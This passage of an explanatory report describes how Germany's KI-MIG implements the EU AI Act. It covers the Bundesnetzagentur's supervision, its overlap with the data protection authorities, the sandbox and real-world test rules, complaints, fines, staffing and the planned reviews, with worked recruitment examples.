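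Article 10(5) allows providers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. The BfDI regards this as a data protection rule that data protection authorities should interpret, and she wanted the law to say so. The Greens included this demand and the binding guidelines in their unsuccessful motion.

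### What they kept

Section 9(4) requires AI supervisors to involve the data protection authorities whenever a case affects those authorities' responsibilities. The 2025 draft had left this rule open. The enacted version does not specify how or when supervisors must involve them, or what happens if the two sides disagree. The government expected the cooperation between authorities to cost the BfDI about 498,000 euros a year.

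Under section 13(2), data protection authorities also assess whether projects in the Bundesnetzagentur's regulatory sandbox meet the AI Act's conditions for reusing personal data there. The BfDI welcomed this. She already runs her own sandbox, ReguLab, and said that the KI-MIG must not restrict such projects.

Article 77 of the AI Act gives further powers to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, where a member state has named them for this purpose. They can obtain documentation on high-risk systems in Annex III if they need it for their work. If the documents are not enough to establish a breach, they can ask the AI supervisor to organise a technical test of the system. The AI supervisor must also cooperate with them when it finds a risk to fundamental rights.

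The AI Act leaves the data protection authorities' powers under data protection law intact. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), they can still investigate, restrict or ban the processing of personal data, whether or not an AI supervisor objects to the AI system involved.

The Court of Justice set rules for such overlaps in a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority. An authority that has to consider data protection in its own proceedings must cooperate with the responsible data protection authority. If the data protection authority is already examining the matter, the other authority may have to wait for its decision. The other authority may not contradict a data protection decision, but it can draw its own conclusions under its own law. The ruling therefore gives the data protection authorities much of the final say, although the KI-MIG does not mention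 this.

### One workplace tool, two supervisors

Suppose a private company uses software that rates its employees and recommends promotions, partly based on their emails. Employment is one of the fields in Annex III, so the Bundesnetzagentur supervises the software under the AI Act, while the Land's data protection authority supervises the company under the GDPR.

An employee who thinks the ratings are unfair can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur. If an Article 77 body is also responsible for the complaint, section 8 requires the agency to forward it to that body. The employee can also go directly to the data protection authority.

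The two authorities then ask different questions:

| | Bundesnetzagentur | Data protection authority |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is the system safe, documented and under human oversight? | May the company use these data for this purpose? |
| Possible finding | The provider did not test the ratings properly | The company had no legal basis for analysing the emails |
| Possible measure | Order the provider to correct the system or withdraw it | Order the company to stop analysing the emails |

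A system can pass review under the AI Act and still fail review under data protection law, for example when a company uses well-tested software to read employees' emails that it has no right to read. A badly tested system also fails the AI Act review even if its data were collected lawfully.

The two reviews overlap if the provider wants to use data on employees' ethnic origin to test the ratings for bias. The Bundesnetzagentur has to know whether this use is lawful before it can judge the provider's testing. It must involve the data protection authority and respect any decision that authority has made. The Bundesnetzagentur then decides whether the tests themselves are good enough.

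## Advice, test environments, complaints and fines at the Bundesnetzagentur

The Bundesnetzagentur helps companies and public bodies follow the AI Act and takes action against those that break it. Its AI Service Desk, which provides this help, was already running when the KI-MIG took effect.

### The AI Service Desk and other advice

In its announcement of 29 July 2026, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) described the desk as a source of guidance for companies, authorities and other organisations, especially start-ups and small and medium-sized companies. An online tool gives them a first estimate of their AI system's risk level. This estimate does not replace a legal assessment, because the provider remains responsible for classifying its system correctly. The desk also provides information on European guidelines and codes of practice and helps organisations build their staff's knowledge of AI.

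The announcement included no usage figures. In its June 2026 resolution, the Bundestag wanted the agency to develop indicators that measure its services and help improve its advice.

Section 12 of the KI-MIG requires the agency to provide this kind of support. It must also offer training, carry out studies, bring companies and researchers together and contribute to technical standards. The government's bill, printed as the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), allows about 3,070 hours of staff time a year for all of this.

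Public bodies can also get advice on a specific case. A city might ask whether its software for sorting benefit applications counts as AI under the Act, and whether it is high-risk. The responsible federal or Land ministry must first sign an agreement with the agency and cover the costs and staff positions. The agency then publishes the main reasons for its advice, so other cities with similar software can use them. Section 12 does not make the advice binding on the Land authority that supervises the city, and it provides no comparable case-specific advice for companies.

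### The regulatory sandbox

Section 13 requires the agency to run at least one regulatory sandbox, where it helps companies identify the relevant requirements, find risks and correct them.

Under Article 57 of the AI Act, participants receive a report on their results, which supervisors and certifiers must take into account favourably. If participants keep to the agreed plan and follow the guidance in good faith, authorities may not fine them for breaches of the Act. Participants remain liable for any damage they cause to others.

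The AI Act gives start-ups and small and medium-sized companies priority access to the sandbox. Section 13 of the KI-MIG extends this priority to universities, their spin-offs and research institutions based in the EU or with a branch there. Their system must come from applied research, and the sandbox must help it reach the EU market more easily or quickly.

Under the AI Act's original timetable, each member state needed a sandbox by 2 August 2026. Four days before that date, the Bundesnetzagentur still described its sandbox as yet to be set up. The European Commission also had to set detailed rules for sandboxes, but had not done so when the government introduced its bill. The digital ministry can add rules for the agency's sandbox without the Bundesrat's consent.

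The Bundesrat welcomed the sandbox but warned that companies would struggle to develop and train systems there without technical infrastructure. The bill's estimate of about 2.5 million euros a year covers only regulatory guidance, not computing infrastructure or data. The Bundesregierung replied that it had calculated the necessary funds.

That reply does not give a start-up working with patient records the secure place it would need to process them, and the planned sandbox does not provide one either. The AI Act does let sandbox participants reuse personal data for certain systems in the public interest, subject to a data protection check. The government intends to revise its cost estimate after a first phase that lasts until 2030.

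The Bundesrat also noted that sandbox participants may have to deal with two authorities. The maker of an AI medical device could receive guidance in the agency's sandbox and then be supervised by the medical device authority. The government confirmed this division and relied on the authorities to cooperate. Conflicting decisions are less likely because the sandbox report is treated favourably, but the second authority can still reach its own conclusion.

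The Länder authorities that supervise AI can open their own sandboxes. The government encouraged this and asked the agency to discuss it with the Länder, but the Länder would have to pay for their own sandboxes.

### Real-world tests and the 30-day rule

Providers can also test high-risk systems under real conditions outside a sandbox. Section 14 requires them to submit a test plan to the responsible supervisor before the system goes on the market or into service. The supervisor must approve the test if it meets the conditions in Article 60 of the AI Act. For example, the people involved must usually give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

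If the provider receives no answer within 30 days of the plan's arrival, approval takes effect automatically. The AI Act allows member states to require express approval instead, but Germany kept the Act's default.

The rule protects companies from slow authorities, since a start-up with limited funding may not survive a long wait for permission. The company must meet the conditions in Article 60 even if the supervisor never replies. Supervisors must also monitor the tests and can stop them.

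But silence can also mean that nobody has read the plan. A badly designed test could then begin on patients or job applicants before a supervisor notices the problem. This risk is greater in the Länder, because the bill allows the Bundesnetzagentur 9,200 staff hours a year for these tests but all the Länder together only about 2,560. That is an average of 160 hours per Land, or about four working weeks.

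The rule is therefore reasonable only if supervisors have enough staff to read every plan in time. But section 14 refers to any answer, so a supervisor could probably prevent automatic approval by asking for missing documents within the 30 days.

### A rejected job applicant complains

Suppose a supermarket chain uses software to rank job applicants, and the postponed duties for high-risk systems already apply. A rejected applicant suspects that the software marked her down for a career break to raise children.

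She can submit her complaint to the Bundesnetzagentur, the central complaints office under section 8. Its complaints system must be accessible and easy to use, and must help people submit precise complaints with adequate reasons. She can also ask the supermarket to explain the software's role in the decision, which may help her give those reasons.

The agency keeps the case because it supervises recruitment software at private companies. If the employer were a city, the agency would forward the complaint to the responsible Land authority and tell the applicant. If she had complained to another AI supervisor by mistake, that authority would have to pass the complaint on to the agency. Other supervisors also send the agency copies of complaints they handle themselves, so it can see problems across the country.

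**Investigation.** Section 11 gives supervisors the powers in the EU's general regulation on market surveillance. The agency can demand documents and data from the software's provider, inspect the company and obtain the software for testing. It can inspect and test remotely, for instance through a programming interface, and use outside technicians. In this case, it could submit pairs of invented CVs that differ only in a career break and compare the rankings.

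The agency's staff may enter business premises during normal business hours. At other times, they may do so only to prevent urgent dangers to public safety and order. The AI Act allows access to source code only if it is necessary and other tests and documents have not been enough.

If a provider closes down, Section 18 makes the person who winds up the company responsible for keeping the technical documents that the AI Act requires, so that the evidence is not lost.

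If the tests show that the software breaches the Act, the agency can order the provider to correct it or withdraw it from the market. If the problem also affects other countries, the agency must inform the Commission and the other member states through the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health.

The provider can challenge the order. Under general German administrative law, a challenge normally suspends an order until the case is decided, unless the authority orders immediate enforcement. Under Section 11, however, a challenge does not suspend BaFin's orders or certain orders on radio equipment and medical devices. A bank must therefore obey an order on its credit scoring immediately, while the provider of the recruitment software may be able to keep selling it during the dispute.

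The KI-MIG sets no deadline for any of these steps. The Greens' unsuccessful motion had called for time limits and a way to track complaints. Even a successful complaint does not give the applicant the job or any compensation. She would have to bring a separate discrimination claim against the supermarket.

### Two levels of fines

The AI Act sets the ceilings for the most important breaches in Article 99. Section 15 of the KI-MIG adds a much lower German ceiling for several others:

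| Breach | Highest fine | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited AI practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover | Article 99 |
| Main duties of providers, users and certifiers, including transparency | €15 million or 3% | Article 99 |
| False or misleading information to authorities or certifiers | €7.5 million or 1% | Article 99 |
| Further breaches listed in section 15 | €50,000 | KI-MIG |

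The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts in Article 99 for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A small provider with a turnover of 10 million euros that breaks one of its main duties can therefore be fined at most 300,000 euros.

Section 15 covers companies that withhold required documents or system logs from an authority, certifiers that fail to report certain decisions, and users of high-risk systems who do not give an affected person the explanation that the AI Act requires. The supermarket could therefore be fined if it deliberately refused to explain the software's role to the applicant, but not if it failed to do so through negligence.

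Failing to carry out a fundamental rights assessment is also subject to the lower maximum fine. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must carry out this assessment before using certain high-risk systems. It must cover whom the system could harm and how the organisation would respond.

Section 17 rules out fines against public bodies, so in practice only the private organisations can be fined. A fine of 50,000 euros is a weak deterrent for a large bank. If the bank fails to provide proper human oversight of its credit scoring, it can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover.

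Under the general German rules on administrative offences, the lower ceiling falls to 25,000 euros for negligence, but an authority can exceed it to take away the profit a company made from the breach. Section 16 excludes these rules for fines under Article 99. It also removes the usual German requirement to link a company's fine to an offence by one of its managers.

Each supervisor imposes the fines in its own field. If a company challenges a fine and the case reaches the public prosecutor, the prosecutor can drop it only with the supervisor's consent. Supervisors can still order a public body to correct or stop using a system.

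### The register and protection for whistleblowers

The Bundesnetzagentur also keeps a register of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure, such as software that controls safety functions in a power grid. Section 20 closes this register to the public. The AI Act places most other high-risk systems from Annex III in an EU database that is largely public.

Providers must register their systems before putting them on the market or into service. Federal public bodies must also register the systems they use, but Länder public bodies are exempt. A private grid operator that buys such a system does not have to register its use. The register can therefore show which systems are available, but it is not a complete record of where they are used.

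Supervisors can get information from the register if they need it for their work, and the agency can share it with the Commission. The Greens' motion also called for a public register of the AI that federal authorities use and its effects on fundamental rights.

The law published in the Bundesgesetzblatt extends Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act to cover breaches of the AI Act, because some breaches, such as a skipped safety test, may be visible only to people inside the company. People who learn of a breach through their work can report it internally or to an official reporting office. Their employer may not punish them for a report that meets the conditions of the Whistleblower Protection Act.

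### Are 43 posts enough?

In the committee debate, the AfD criticised the law for creating 49 million euros of extra costs a year and 43 new posts at the Bundesnetzagentur. Both figures match the bill, but the 49 million euros is the estimated yearly cost for all federal, Länder and municipal authorities together. The Bundesnetzagentur's own budget needs are about 13.5 million euros a year until 2028. Of its 43 new posts, 33.2 are for specialist work and 9.8 for support such as IT and personnel.

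The bill also estimates how much time the agency's staff will spend on each task:

| Task | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Market surveillance, including the independent chamber | 28,480 |
| Complaints | 9,216 |
| Real-world tests | 9,200 |
| Coordination and Competence Centre | 6,400 |
| Regulatory sandbox | 5,328 |
| Advice and other support for innovation | 3,072 |
| Single point of contact | 2,800 |
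| Fines | 2,656 |
| Authorising certifiers | 1,600 |

These figures are rough because federal authorities had little comparable experience and found it hard to estimate their workload. The last row covers a general role as notifying authority, which the enacted law does not give the agency.

The estimate for complaints implies that the agency's staff could handle about 920 a year if each took ten hours. A single widely used recruitment tool could affect far more applicants than that, so the agency could quickly reach its limits.

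The Greens demanded enough posts and funding, and wanted the agency to fill the posts soon after the law took effect. Die Linke called for enough staff and expertise at all the responsible authorities. Neither party named a figure in the committee report. The government accepted that the agency might need more staff later, but wanted to decide this after the official reviews.

The bill does not create the posts itself. According to the bill, the responsible ministry should offset the extra posts within its own budget. By contrast, the companies that BaFin supervises pay for its work, and under the KI-MIG they also have to reimburse it for certain AI inspections. This seems to conflict with the government's statement that the law creates no further costs for businesses.

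### Enforcement since July 2026 and the coming reviews

The KI-MIG does not require the Bundesnetzagentur to publish the number of complaints, investigations or fines. The Greens had asked for a regular public analysis of complaints to reveal patterns and common causes. The independent chamber's yearly report to the Bundestag covers only the chamber's field. Under the AI Act, Germany must also report its fines to the Commission every year.

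Section 19 requires the government to review the system twice and report the results to the Bundestag:

| | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 29 January 2028 | 29 July 2029 |
| Main subject | Early experience with the authorities' tasks and cooperation | Whether the structure is effective, supports innovation and avoids bureaucracy |
| Evidence | Experience of the authorities, including data protection and competition authorities | Also the views of companies, consumer groups, trade unions and civil society, and the authorities' resources |

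The first review will come too early to cover most of the work on high-risk systems. Under the dates in the Commission's proposal, the duties for sensitive uses such as recruitment could start as late as December 2027, less than two months before that review is due. By the second review, supervisors would have about 20 months of experience with these uses and a year with AI in regulated products.

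Section 19 also does not require an independent evaluator, so the government can assess the structure it designed. The Bundestag's digital committee plans to provide some outside scrutiny by discussing the law every six months with experts from public authorities, business, civil society and research.
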